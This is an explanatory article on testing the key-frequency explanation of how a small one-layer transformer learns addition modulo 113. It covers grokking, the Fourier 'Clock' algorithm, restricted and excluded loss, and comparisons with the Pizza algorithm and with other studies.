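# Restricted and excluded loss: testing the key-frequency explanation of modular addition in a small transformer

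## The task, the network and the algorithm it is said to have learned

Restricted loss and excluded loss are measurements used to test an explanation of how a small neural network adds numbers. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) traced the network's answers to sine and cosine waves at five frequencies. Restricted loss is the network's error when only those waves are kept in its output, and excluded loss is its error when only those waves are removed.

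### The task and the network

The task is addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. A sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, so 70 + 50 = 120 becomes 7. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to pick the correct answer, c, from 113 possibilities. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of inputs, few enough to check every one. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest.

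The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Nothing in this input marks 71 as the neighbour of 70, or 112 as the neighbour of 0. If the trained network represents the numbers as points on a circle, it learned to do so from pairs and their answers alone.

Most of the analysis concerns one network, the mainline model. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer. It takes a, b and an equals sign as input. An embedding matrix, in effect a lookup table, turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. There the information passes through 512 hidden neurons, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A final set of weights turns the result into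 113 scores, one for each possible answer. Nanda and colleagues left out LayerNorm, a rescaling step that most transformers have.

A transformer also has a side path, the skip connection, that lets information bypass the hidden neurons. When Nanda and colleagues set this path to zero, the network's accuracy did not change. Its loss rose almost fourfold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, but remained very small. To a good approximation, the scores are therefore a linear function of the 512 neuron activations, given by a single matrix, the neuron-logit map W_L.

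They trained the network with AdamW, a standard optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero at every update, so a weight stays large only if reducing the loss keeps pushing it back up. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each consisting of one update computed from all the training pairs.

### Logits, loss and the score of a blind guess

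The 113 scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(c) = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit of j) over all 113 answers j

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. The loss on one input is the cross-entropy, −ln p(right answer), and the loss on a set of inputs is the average over the set. A network that gives the right answer probability 1 has a loss of 0.

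A uniform guess gives every answer probability 1/113, for a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. This chance loss is the natural baseline for judging a damaged network, but a network that puts most of its probability on wrong answers can exceed it. For example, a network that gives the right answer a probability of 1/1000 has a loss of 6.9. The finished mainline model has a test loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability about one four-millionth below 1.

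### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered that small transformers can start to answer unseen examples correctly long after they have fitted their training examples, and named this phenomenon grokking. Their most striking case was division modulo 97, with half of all equations in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out equations barely improved before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step one million. The loss on held-out equations rose during much of that delay.

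The mainline model follows the same course on a shorter timescale. Training accuracy soon reaches 100% and training loss falls sharply, while test accuracy stays low and test loss stays high. At around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues saw this with all five random initialisations they tried. All five runs had memorised the training data by about epoch 1,400, but test accuracy jumped at a different time in each.

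Whether the delay appears depends on the settings. The networks grokked with 30% to 50% of the pairs in the training set. With 60% or more they generalised at once, and with 10% or 20% they had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. They also did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Grokking does not always require this, since Power and colleagues had turned weight decay off for their division run.

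The training and test curves don't show what changed inside the network. A network that has memorized 3,830 answers and one that can add look much the same on the training curve, and the test curve shows only when the ability to add became strong enough to overcome whatever was interfering with it. Nanda and colleagues wanted a measurement that changes earlier, which required an account of the computation the trained network performs.

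### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

They say the network adds numbers by adding angles, a method they call Fourier multiplication. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) renamed it the Clock algorithm, because people do the same thing when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

A frequency is a whole number k, with w_k = 2πk/113. The number a corresponds to the angle w_k·a, which makes k full turns as a goes from 0 to 113. Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same cosine, so there are 56 different frequencies to choose from. For each frequency it uses, the algorithm has four steps.

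1. Turn a into the two numbers x_a = cos(w_k a) and y_a = sin(w_k a), and turn b into x_b and y_b in the same way. These are the coordinates of two points on a circle.

2. Multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b in all four ways. This gives the product terms: x_a·x_b, y_a·y_b, y_a·x_b and x_a·y_b.

3. Combine the products with the addition formulas from school trigonometry:

   cos(w_k(a+b)) = x_a·x_b − y_a·y_b

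   sin(w_k(a+b)) = y_a·x_b + x_a·y_b

4. For each possible answer c, which has coordinates x_c and y_c on the same circle, compute

   cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = x_c·cos(w_k(a+b)) + y_c·sin(w_k(a+b))

   and add up the results over the frequencies in use. That sum, with some weight on each frequency, is the logit of c.

The cosine in step 4 reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is exactly when c is the right answer. The algorithm needs no separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn of the circle returns the angle to where it was.

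For 70 + 50 at frequency 14, the number 70 sits 76/113 of the way round the circle, because 14 × 70 = 980, which leaves a remainder of 76 when divided by 113. By the same arithmetic, 50 sits 22/113 of the way round. The product of the two cosines is −0.159 and the product of the two sines is −0.831, so step 3 gives −0.159 + 0.831 = 0.672. This is the cosine of the angle 98/113 of the way round, where the number 7 sits, because 14 × 7 = 98. Step 4 therefore gives c = 7 a score of 1.

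Step 2 is the hardest for a neural network because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which no linear map can do. Nanda and colleagues place this multiplication in the attention heads and the hidden neurons, the two parts of the network that are not linear. Step 1 is only a lookup, because the embedding matrix has separate entries for each of the 113 numbers and can store a sine wave as easily as any other list of values. Steps 3 and 4 are sums with fixed coefficients, which a matrix such as W_L can compute in a single multiplication.

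### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle, a single frequency would be enough to identify the right answer. Because 113 is prime, cos(w_k x) equals 1 only when x is a multiple of 113, so the right answer always has the highest score, but the margin can be very small. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 is off by 14 × 8 = 112 steps round the circle, one short of a full turn, and its score is 0.998. For 70 + 50, the wrong answers 15 and 112 have scores within two thousandths of the score for the right answer, 7.

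Frequency 35 corrects this weakness by giving an answer 8 away a score of −0.990. But the two frequencies together still give an answer 16 away a score of 1.955 out of a possible 2. Frequency 52 helps here, with a score of −0.651. (The appendix by Nanda and colleagues prints −0.56, but the formula gives −0.651.) The cosines for all five frequencies of the mainline model are as follows.

| Frequency k | Right answer | 8 away | 16 away |
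|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.395 | 2.590 |

When the five waves are weighted equally, the strongest wrong answer is 16 away from the right one. The right answer leads it by 2.41, compared with a lead of 0.0015 over the strongest wrong answer when frequency 14 is used alone.

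The size of the lead matters because the softmax depends on the gaps between logits. To reach a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with frequency 14 alone, the network would have to multiply its cosine wave by about 10,000. With five equally weighted waves, multiplying each by about 7 is enough. Larger factors require larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, put this in general form. Suppose there are n possible answers, and the network adds up cosines of equal height at m frequencies drawn at random. Then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

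m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and a lead of a tenth of the maximum score (δ = 0.1), the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies suffice. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues found trained networks that work with a single frequency, but rarely, and only at the edges of their search over training settings. The mainline model uses five, and the other four initialisations of the same network learned three or four.

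Modular addition does not require a network to use only a handful of frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 23, and its 512 neurons together covered all 11 available frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a similar contrast among networks trained on addition modulo 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embedding, against about 75% in two networks without attention. (One of the transformer's five was frequency 0, which is a constant and not a wave.) So the claim that the mainline model relies on five frequencies out of 56 could have turned out false.

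### The key-frequency hypothesis and the larger claim

Nanda and colleagues identified five key frequencies from the mainline model's weights: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The key-frequency hypothesis is that the network's correct answers come only from these frequencies.

Sufficiency is the claim that the network still answers correctly when everything except the key frequencies is removed from the logits. Restricted loss tests this and should stay low if the claim is true. Necessity is the claim that the network stops answering correctly when only the key frequencies are removed. Excluded loss tests this and should be high.

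Either claim can hold without the other. A network could have both a working trigonometric circuit and a complete memorised table of its training pairs. On those pairs the circuit would be sufficient but not necessary, because the table would still supply the answers. This is a realistic worry for a network that memorised first. Conversely, if the five waves only narrowed the choice to a few candidates and some other component picked among them, the waves would be necessary but not sufficient.

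The Fourier multiplication algorithm is a broader claim than the key-frequency hypothesis. It covers every step from input to output, from the circle in the embedding, through the products in the middle, to the sums that W_L reads out. Restricted and excluded loss depend only on the logits, which come at the end. For the mainline model, the logits form a table of 113 × 113 × 113 numbers, about 1.44 million. A computer that looked up its answers in a stored copy of this table would have the same restricted and excluded loss as the network, even though it never multiplied sines by cosines.

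The stored table is a thought experiment, but Zhong and colleagues found a real network with a different route. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and fixed the attention of one of them, so that it no longer varied with the input. That network placed the numbers on circles, as in step 1. It then took the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles, a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm and that needs an absolute value where the Clock needs a product. Its logits at one frequency have the form

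|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's formula times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. For a given pair, the factor is the same for every c, so the right answer still gets the highest score unless the factor is close to zero.

How well a formula fits the logits is not enough to tell the two algorithms apart. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial Pizza logits and fitted the Clock's waves to them. The fit reproduced 81% of the variation, as did a fit of the Pizza formula to artificial Clock logits. A network can therefore rely on a few frequencies, and closely fit a formula built from them, without following the intermediate steps that Nanda and colleagues describe. The logits can still distinguish the two algorithms, because in a Pizza network the right answer's logit depends strongly on the difference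 between a and b. Zhong and colleagues use that dependence to recognise the algorithm.

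## Finding the key frequencies and splitting the logits

Computing either loss requires a list of the key frequencies and a way to separate their contribution to the logits from everything else. Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the network's weights and separated their contribution using a two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits.

### Reading the frequencies off the weights

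The neuron-logit map W_L is a table with 113 rows, one for each answer, and 512 columns, one for each hidden neuron. Each column shows how much its neuron adds to each answer's logit per unit of activation. If the model uses the Fourier multiplication algorithm, the numbers in a column should rise and fall in waves as the answer c goes from 0 to 112, because step 4 multiplies by cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c).

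A Fourier transform finds such waves by rewriting any list of 113 numbers as a weighted sum of 113 fixed lists: a constant, plus a cosine and a sine at each of the 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues transformed all 512 columns, which gives each frequency k a list of 512 cosine weights, u_k, and a list of 512 sine weights, v_k. If both lists are close to zero, no neuron contributes that frequency to the answers. The key frequencies are those with "nontrivial coefficients", a rule without a numerical cutoff.

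A cutoff is hardly necessary for the mainline model, because only five frequencies have lists of appreciable size. When Nanda and colleagues rebuilt W_L from only those five, the error was under 0.55% of the map's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), or about 3 parts in 100,000 of the squared norm. Nearly everything the neurons contribute to the answers therefore passes through ten directions, a u_k and a v_k for each key frequency.

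The embedding matrix gives a slightly different list. It has six frequencies of non-negligible size, but later parts of the network make significant use of only five, so a list taken from the embedding would include one that the answers barely depend on.

The transform of W_L is taken over the answers c, whereas the two losses keep or remove waves in the inputs a and b, and the frequencies need not match. For each pair of inputs, the neurons produce ten numbers along the ten directions, and those numbers fix all 113 logits almost exactly. In principle, the numbers could vary from pair to pair without any pattern, as they might in a network that had memorised its answers, and W_L would still show five clean frequencies. In the study notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a reader of the paper makes a similar point, that W_L shows how the network handles −c but not how it computes a + b.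 This makes the tests that follow more useful, because choosing the list of frequencies from W_L does not guarantee that the network will pass them.

### Other ways to choose

The key frequencies can also be found from the neurons' activations. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) works through a course version of the analysis, using a trained network with the same five key frequencies as the mainline model. For each neuron, the code adds up the squared strength of its response at each frequency in a and b, then picks the frequency with the largest total. For all 512 neurons, this is one of the five key frequencies. (The code checks only frequencies 1 to 55, but leaving out 56 does no harm here.) The neurons' response to the inputs therefore gives the same list as their effect on the answers, although the two calculations use different numbers.

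Balcells then assigned a neuron to a frequency only if that frequency accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. This left 79 neurons unassigned. They fire on nearly every input and respond to the same five frequencies, but each is less dominated by a single frequency.

A second alternative is to remove frequencies one at a time and keep those whose removal raises the loss. Nanda and colleagues tested all 56 frequencies in the logits this way. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other did not raise it. They also suggest a version of excluded loss that doesn't require a list of key frequencies, in which excluded loss is computed separately for each of the 56 frequencies and the largest value is used. Its curves during training look broadly similar to those of the original version.

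The cutoff can matter a lot with this method. Balcells started from a loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and removed the contribution of one group of neurons at a time.

| Group of neurons | Number of neurons | Loss without the group |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency 14 | 44 | 0.00020 |
| Frequency 35 | 93 | 0.00046 |
| Frequency 41 | 145 | 0.0019 |
| Frequency 42 | 87 | 0.0052 |
| Frequency 52 | 64 | 0.024 |
| Unassigned | 79 | 0.0000011 |

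If key frequencies were chosen by how much removing each one raises the loss, a cutoff of 0.01 would keep only frequency 52, a cutoff of 0.001 would keep three, and keeping all five would require a cutoff near 0.0001. The number of neurons in a frequency's group is a poor guide to its importance. Frequency 41 has more than twice as many neurons as frequency 52, but removing it raises the loss by less than a tenth as much. Choosing frequencies by loss also means that the increase in loss from removing them can't be independent evidence that the choice is right.

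In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) used accuracy instead. They trained five transformers on addition modulo 113 and rewrote each layer's activations as a set of directions, ranked by their effect on the next layer. They kept only the directions and connections needed for 99.9% accuracy, and labelled each direction with the waves that explain most of its variation. In the simplest of the five networks, the most important frequencies were 49, 38 and 36. An accuracy-based rule is more lenient than one based on loss. All the losses in the table above are far below chance, so a network without any one of these groups could still give nearly every right answer a high probability.

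### How the set varies from run to run

Addition modulo 113 favours no particular frequency. If every number is multiplied by the same constant, say 3, correct sums remain correct, but a wave at one frequency becomes a wave at another. In the discussion of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the blog post that preceded the paper, Nanda says there is a separate solution for each of the 56 frequencies. These solutions are analogous but lie far apart in weight space, and reordering the neurons does not turn one into another.

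The random starting weights strongly affect which frequencies a network ends up with. The other four initialisations that Nanda and colleagues tried gave the sets {2, 9, 19, 31}, {40, 44, 53}, {31, 45, 49, 52} and {17, 32, 42, 51}. Only two of the mainline model's frequencies, 42 and 52, reappear, once each. Anyone who computes restricted or excluded loss for a new network therefore has to find its key frequencies first.

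The number of frequencies also varies, especially when training conditions change. The last column of this table gives the variance explained when Nanda and colleagues fitted the logits with waves cos(w_k(a+b−c)) at the listed frequencies.

| Network | Key frequencies | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mainline model, 30% of pairs | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 95% |
| 50% of pairs | 2, 17, 31, 41, 44 | 91.2% |
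| 70% of pairs | 14, 15, 26 | 99.0% |
| 80% of pairs | 38, 41 | 63.9% |
| Two layers, best of five runs | 14, 18, 29 | 91.8% |
| Dropout of 50%, one of three runs | 1, 4, 26, 46, 47, 55 | 89.4% |
| Dropout of 20%, one of three runs | 1, 4, 7, 17, 22, 33, 40, 49, 55 | 71.3% |

The run with 80% of the pairs is peculiar because it reached a test loss of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, about as good as the others, with only two frequencies on its list. Two waves of equal height at frequencies 38 and 41 would give the right answer a score of 2 and an answer 3 away from it a score of 1.85. That is a lead of 0.15, compared with 2.41 for the mainline model's five frequencies. The fit also leaves more than a third of the variation in the logits unexplained. Either the rule missed something in this network, or the network uses its two frequencies in a way the formula doesn't describe.

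With dropout, the lists of key frequencies are longer and less certain. Nanda and colleagues measured how concentrated the frequencies are with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The embeddings of networks trained with dropout had coefficients of 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the other networks in the comparison. W_L was more concentrated than the embeddings, at 0.45 to 0.56 with dropout and 0.68 to 0.91 without it. When strengths decrease gradually, the list depends on the chosen cutoff. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the networks with dropout needed longer training, and that dropout makes redundant copies of a network's computation more likely.

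A spectrum can also look spread out if the transform doesn't suit the task. Nguyen's *The Discrete Log Clock* studies a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. The model's embedding seems to use every frequency under the ordinary Fourier transform, but it is highly sparse under a transform built for multiplication. The ordinary transform is the natural one for addition.

### Splitting the logits into waves

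The next step is to separate the key frequencies from the rest of the logits. For a fixed answer c, each pair (a, b) has one logit, so the logits form a table with 113 rows and 113 columns. The same procedure applies to all 113 tables, one for each answer.

A two-dimensional Fourier transform writes a table as a weighted sum of 12,769 standard tables, as many as there are pairs of inputs. The tutorial *Frequency-Domain Analysis and Fourier Transforms* gives code for building them. Take one of the 113 one-dimensional functions for a, take another for b, and multiply them. The results fall into three groups:

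- 1 constant, from multiplying the constant by itself.
- 224 linear terms, which are waves in a alone (112) or in b alone (112).
- 12,544 products of a wave in a and a wave in b (112 × 112).

Most of the products mix two frequencies, as in cos(w_14 a)·cos(w_35 b). Only 224 use the same frequency for both inputs, four for each of the 56 frequencies. The product terms in step 2 of the algorithm are all same-frequency products.

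The standard tables are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two of them entry by entry and summing the results gives zero. To measure how much of a standard table is in a logit table, the code scales the standard table to length 1, multiplies the two tables entry by entry and sums the results. Because the standard tables are orthogonal, removing one component leaves all the others unchanged. According to *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, the notebook that Nanda and colleagues released also writes out these tables explicitly instead of calling a ready-made two-dimensional transform.

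Suppose a network followed the algorithm perfectly and used only frequency 14. Its logit for the answer 7 would be cos(w_14(a+b−7)), and since 14 × 7 = 98, the cosine and sine of 7's angle are 0.672 and −0.741. The whole table of 12,769 logits would then reduce to

0.672·(x_a·x_b − y_a·y_b) − 0.741·(y_a·x_b + x_a·y_b)

with a weight of zero on all but four of the standard tables. The mainline model comes close to this pattern. Nanda and colleagues found only 20 components of significant size in its logits, the four product terms at each of the five key frequencies.

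### Forty, twenty or ten components

"Keeping the key frequencies" can mean three different things. Each frequency has four linear terms (a cosine and a sine for each input) and four product terms. With five key frequencies, one can keep all 40 of these components or only the 20 products. The third option is narrower and follows from rearranging the addition formulas:

x_a·x_b = ½·[cos(w_k(a−b)) + cos(w_k(a+b))]

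y_a·y_b = ½·[cos(w_k(a−b)) − cos(w_k(a+b))]

y_a·x_b = ½·[sin(w_k(a+b)) + sin(w_k(a−b))]

x_a·y_b = ½·[sin(w_k(a+b)) − sin(w_k(a−b))]

For each frequency, the four product terms combine into two functions of the sum a + b and two functions of the difference a − b. Five frequencies therefore give 20 products, which correspond to 10 sum directions and 10 difference directions. The algorithm uses only the sum directions, because knowing the difference between two numbers doesn't help determine their sum.

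| Version | Kept at each key frequency | Total for five |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 4 linear terms and 4 products | 40 |
| Products | 4 products | 20 |
| Sum directions | cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) | 10 |

Nanda and colleagues are inconsistent about which version they use. In their ablation experiments, they remove all but 40 components. When they define restricted loss, they keep the constant and 20 other terms, which they identify with the cosines and sines of w_k(a+b). But five frequencies give only ten such functions. Most likely, the 20 terms are the products used to build those ten functions, in which case the difference directions stay in as well. The course code that Balcells reproduces, much of it by Nanda, avoids the ambiguity by projecting the logits onto the ten sum directions.

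In the finished mainline model, the difference directions are small. One of the model's ten directions has frequency 52, and along it the neurons produce 60.5·x_a·x_b − 65.5·y_a·y_b. This equals 63.0·cos(w_52(a+b)) − 2.5·cos(w_52(a−b)), so the unwanted wave is about 4% as high as the useful one. The other nine directions are at least as clean. The reported losses still differ. The 40-component version in the paper has a loss of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, while the ten-component version in Balcells's notebook has a loss of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, averaged over all pairs rather than only the test pairs.

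The versions could diverge more at earlier checkpoints. Balcells found that the attention heads began to weigh a and b equally only around epoch 9,000 to 10,000. Before that, the network may treat 70 + 50 differently from 50 + 70. The function sin(w_k(a−b)) can represent this difference because it changes sign when a and b are swapped. The 20-component version would keep the difference.

Even the broadest version discards information that would help to identify the algorithm. In the Pizza formula, each wave comes with a factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, whose average is 2/π, or about 0.64. That average, multiplied by the wave, lies entirely in the sum directions. The largest remaining part is

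(2/(3π))·[cos(w_k(2a−c)) + cos(w_k(2b−c))]

which consists of linear terms at twice the original frequency. For the mainline model's frequencies, doubling gives 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9, none of which is on the list. All three versions would therefore remove this part and leave ordinary Clock waves at 64% of their height. These waves hold 8/π², or 81%, of the variation in Pizza logits, the same share that Sager and colleagues found when they fitted the Clock's waves to them. Restricted loss would make a Pizza network look like a Clock network.

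The same choice arises for excluded loss. Nanda and colleagues define it as the loss after removing the key frequencies from the logits, but they don't specify how many components to remove for each frequency. The course code subtracts only the two sum directions, one frequency at a time.

### The constant term

The constant component of a logit table is its average over all 12,769 input pairs. Each of the 113 answers has its own constant, which is the same whatever a and b are. These constants bias the network towards some answers unless they are all equal. Equal constants have no effect, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

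The mainline model's logits include a constant for each answer, even though its final layer has no bias terms, the usual source of such constants. Its hidden neurons can never output a negative number, so their average activations are positive, and W_L turns those averages into the constants.

Nanda and colleagues keep the constant when they compute restricted loss. Projecting onto the ten sum directions removes it, since a wave averages to zero over all the pairs, so the course code adds the original averages back in a step called "bias correction". Without this step, the loss would reflect the removal of both the other waves and a fixed preference among the answers. The code skips the correction for excluded loss because subtracting waves that average to zero does not change the constant.

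## Keeping only the key frequencies: the test of sufficiency

Nanda and colleagues tested sufficiency on the finished mainline model. They kept the 40 components of its logits at the five key frequencies, set the other 12,729 to zero and computed the loss from what remained, without changing any weights. This test also removes the constant, unlike the restricted loss they tracked during training. The filter treats waves in a + b and waves in a − b alike, so it does not favour the right answers.

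Instead of rising, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸.

Losses this small are easier to compare as logit gaps. When the loss L is close to zero, a single wrong answer with a logit ln(1/L) below the right answer's would produce the same loss. This gap is 15.2 in the original network and 16.4 after the deletion, so the 70% drop in loss corresponds to a gap about 8% wider.

### Other versions of the test

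Nanda and colleagues also tried keeping less, or filtering the neurons instead of the logits.

| What remains of the mainline model | Loss | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.2 |
| 40 components of the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.4 |
| Ten read-out directions of the neuron activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.9 |
| Sum directions of each neuron's activation | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.7 |
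| Five fitted cosines in place of the logits | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.9 |

Nanda and colleagues projected the 512 activations onto the ten read-out directions, the lists u_k and v_k, and discarded the rest. This is the least demanding version of the test, because other directions barely affect the output of W_L and the activations may still vary with a and b in any way.

Changes of a few percent in these tests mean little. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines of one frequency, the loss rose by 3%. Balcells ran nearly the same test, filtering the same number of neurons to keep only the waves at each neuron's own frequency, and the loss fell by 7%.

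The improvement from the main test is much larger than that, and it also appears in other networks. In the four other initialisations, the original losses were between 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.33 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced them to between 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 6.2 × 10⁻⁸, a drop of 70% to 74%.

A natural control is to keep the same number of frequencies chosen at random. Sager and colleagues did this with networks trained on addition modulo 31, filtering the inputs instead of the logits. They ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, kept the top few and measured test accuracy, then compared the result with 20 random draws per network. The networks relied on a small set of leading frequencies, though one trained with a different learning rule relied on more frequencies.

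The largest improvement comes from Balcells's notebook, which keeps only the ten sum directions of the logits and adds back the constant. The loss fell from 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁹, a factor of 191, and the equivalent lead grew from 15.4 to 20.7.

The notebook starts from a slightly lower loss than the paper, even though both use the 40,000-epoch stage of training. The notebook's averaging over all pairs doesn't explain the difference, because Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, also averaged over all pairs and obtained 2.412 × 10⁻⁷, in line with the paper. A likelier cause is that Balcells's code drops the network's 114th output, for the equals sign, before applying the softmax. This output is never the right answer.

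The size of the notebook's improvement is harder to explain. The fitted cosines and the neurons filtered to their sum directions also contain only waves in a + b, yet their losses are about 45 and 53 times higher than 1.05 × 10⁻⁹. Because W_L is linear, filtering the neurons and filtering the logits should give nearly the same result. The cause of the gap is unclear, so 1.05 × 10⁻⁹ deserves less weight than the paper's results, which agree with one another fairly well.

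### Five cosines in place of 1.44 million logits

The fitted-cosine test discards the network's logits altogether. Nanda and colleagues approximated them with the formula

logit of c ≈ Σ α_k · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

with one coefficient α_k for each key frequency, chosen by ordinary least squares. These five numbers reproduced 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues used the formula's values as the logits, the loss was 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Because the formula depends only on a + b − c, this loss is the same for every pair, whether or not the pair was in the training set.

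The evidence that the logits consist mainly of the formula's cosine waves is the 95% figure, not the low loss. Every cosine in the formula peaks at the right answer, so any five positive coefficients would rank that answer first, and large enough coefficients would make the loss as small as desired. The low loss does show that the waves in the logits are large enough to give a low loss on their own, because least squares fitted the coefficients to the network's logits and not to the correct answers.

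Variance explained has its own weakness. Suppose a network added 5 to the logit of the right answer and changed nothing else. In logits as large as the mainline model's, this spike would reduce the loss by a factor of nearly 150 but account for only about 0.2% of the variation, so a formula could miss it completely and still explain 99.8%. The 40-component test complements variance explained because it would detect the spike. The spike contains all 56 frequencies in equal amounts, so the filter would delete most of it.

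The fit is also close for other moduli. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks on addition modulo 53 and five on addition modulo 109. The formula explained 88.5% to 98.2% of the variation in the first group and 95.2% to 98.5% in the second.

### What a pass establishes

Passing the 40-component test shows that the key frequencies in the output contain enough information to answer correctly. Balcells says the neuron version of the result "fails to disprove" the hypothesis rather than proving it, since a worse loss would have counted against it.

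Passing this test doesn't show how the network computed those frequencies, since the logits of a network using the Pizza algorithm would also pass. It also doesn't rule out a second mechanism that could answer correctly on its own, which the test of necessity checks for.

In the notebook, the loss with only the sum directions is the same on the training pairs as on all pairs. The filter makes this almost inevitable, because once only functions of a + b remain, all 113 pairs with the same sum have identical logits, whether or not the network saw them in training. The two averages could differ only if some sums were more common in the training set than others. The match therefore does not by itself show, as Balcells infers, that the waves in those directions serve only the general solution and not the memorised one.

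### Why deleting information lowers the loss

The network does better when most of its output is deleted. The usual explanation is that the deleted part is noise. Nanda and colleagues use that word, and Balcells calls it approximation error, left by weights that are good enough but not perfect.

One possible source is imperfect cancellation between neurons. Each neuron contributes unwanted waves along with the useful ones. *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition* explains that the unwanted waves cancel when the neurons' phases are spread out. The mainline model has only 44 to 145 neurons per key frequency, so the cancellation may well be incomplete.

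Noise raises the average loss even if it helps as often as it hurts. A small loss is approximately the sum of exp(−m) over the wrong answers, where m is the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's. If noise is equally likely to lower or raise a margin by 2, it multiplies that margin's term by either 7.4 or 0.14, which averages to 3.8.

If the noise in the margin is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance s², the average has a simple form:

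average of exp(−(m + noise)) = exp(−m) · exp(s²/2)

The noise multiplies the loss by exp(s²/2), so removing it divides the loss by that factor. For the mainline model, the loss falls from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, a factor of 3.33, which gives s ≈ 1.6. The other four initialisations also give s ≈ 1.6, and the notebook's factor of 191 gives s ≈ 3.2. These disturbances are modest compared with a lead of about 15, but the exponential magnifies their effect on the loss.

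These values are estimates that depend on the noise assumption, and nobody measured s directly in these tests. The deleted components are fixed functions of a and b, so they are random only in the sense that they have no useful relation to the right answer.

The unexplained variation in the logits allows a rough check:

- Five equally high waves with a loss of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ would each have a height of about 7.4, for a total logit variance of about 137.
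- Fuentes and colleagues found that the key frequencies explain 96.9% of the variance after subtracting each pair's average logit, which has no effect on the softmax. That leaves an unexplained variance of about 4.4 per logit.
- If the errors in different logits are independent, the margin between two of them has a standard deviation of about 3.0. Gaussian noise of this size would multiply the loss by about 80.

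Removing the noise should then reduce the loss about 80-fold. The fitted cosines reduced it fivefold, and the notebook's filter reduced it 191-fold. The noise explanation therefore predicts the direction of the change, but its size only very roughly. Part of the unexplained variation may not be random, or may help the network on some pairs.

### Modular subtraction, where the test fails

A network can answer correctly even when its key frequencies alone are not sufficient. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs and three random seeds. For addition, keeping only the key frequencies halved the loss, from 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁸. For subtraction, it raised the loss from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.71.

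A loss of 0.71 is far below 4.57, the chance loss for 97 answers, and corresponds to a typical probability of 49% for the right answer. So the key frequencies still carry much of the answer in subtraction, but they are far from sufficient to match the full network.

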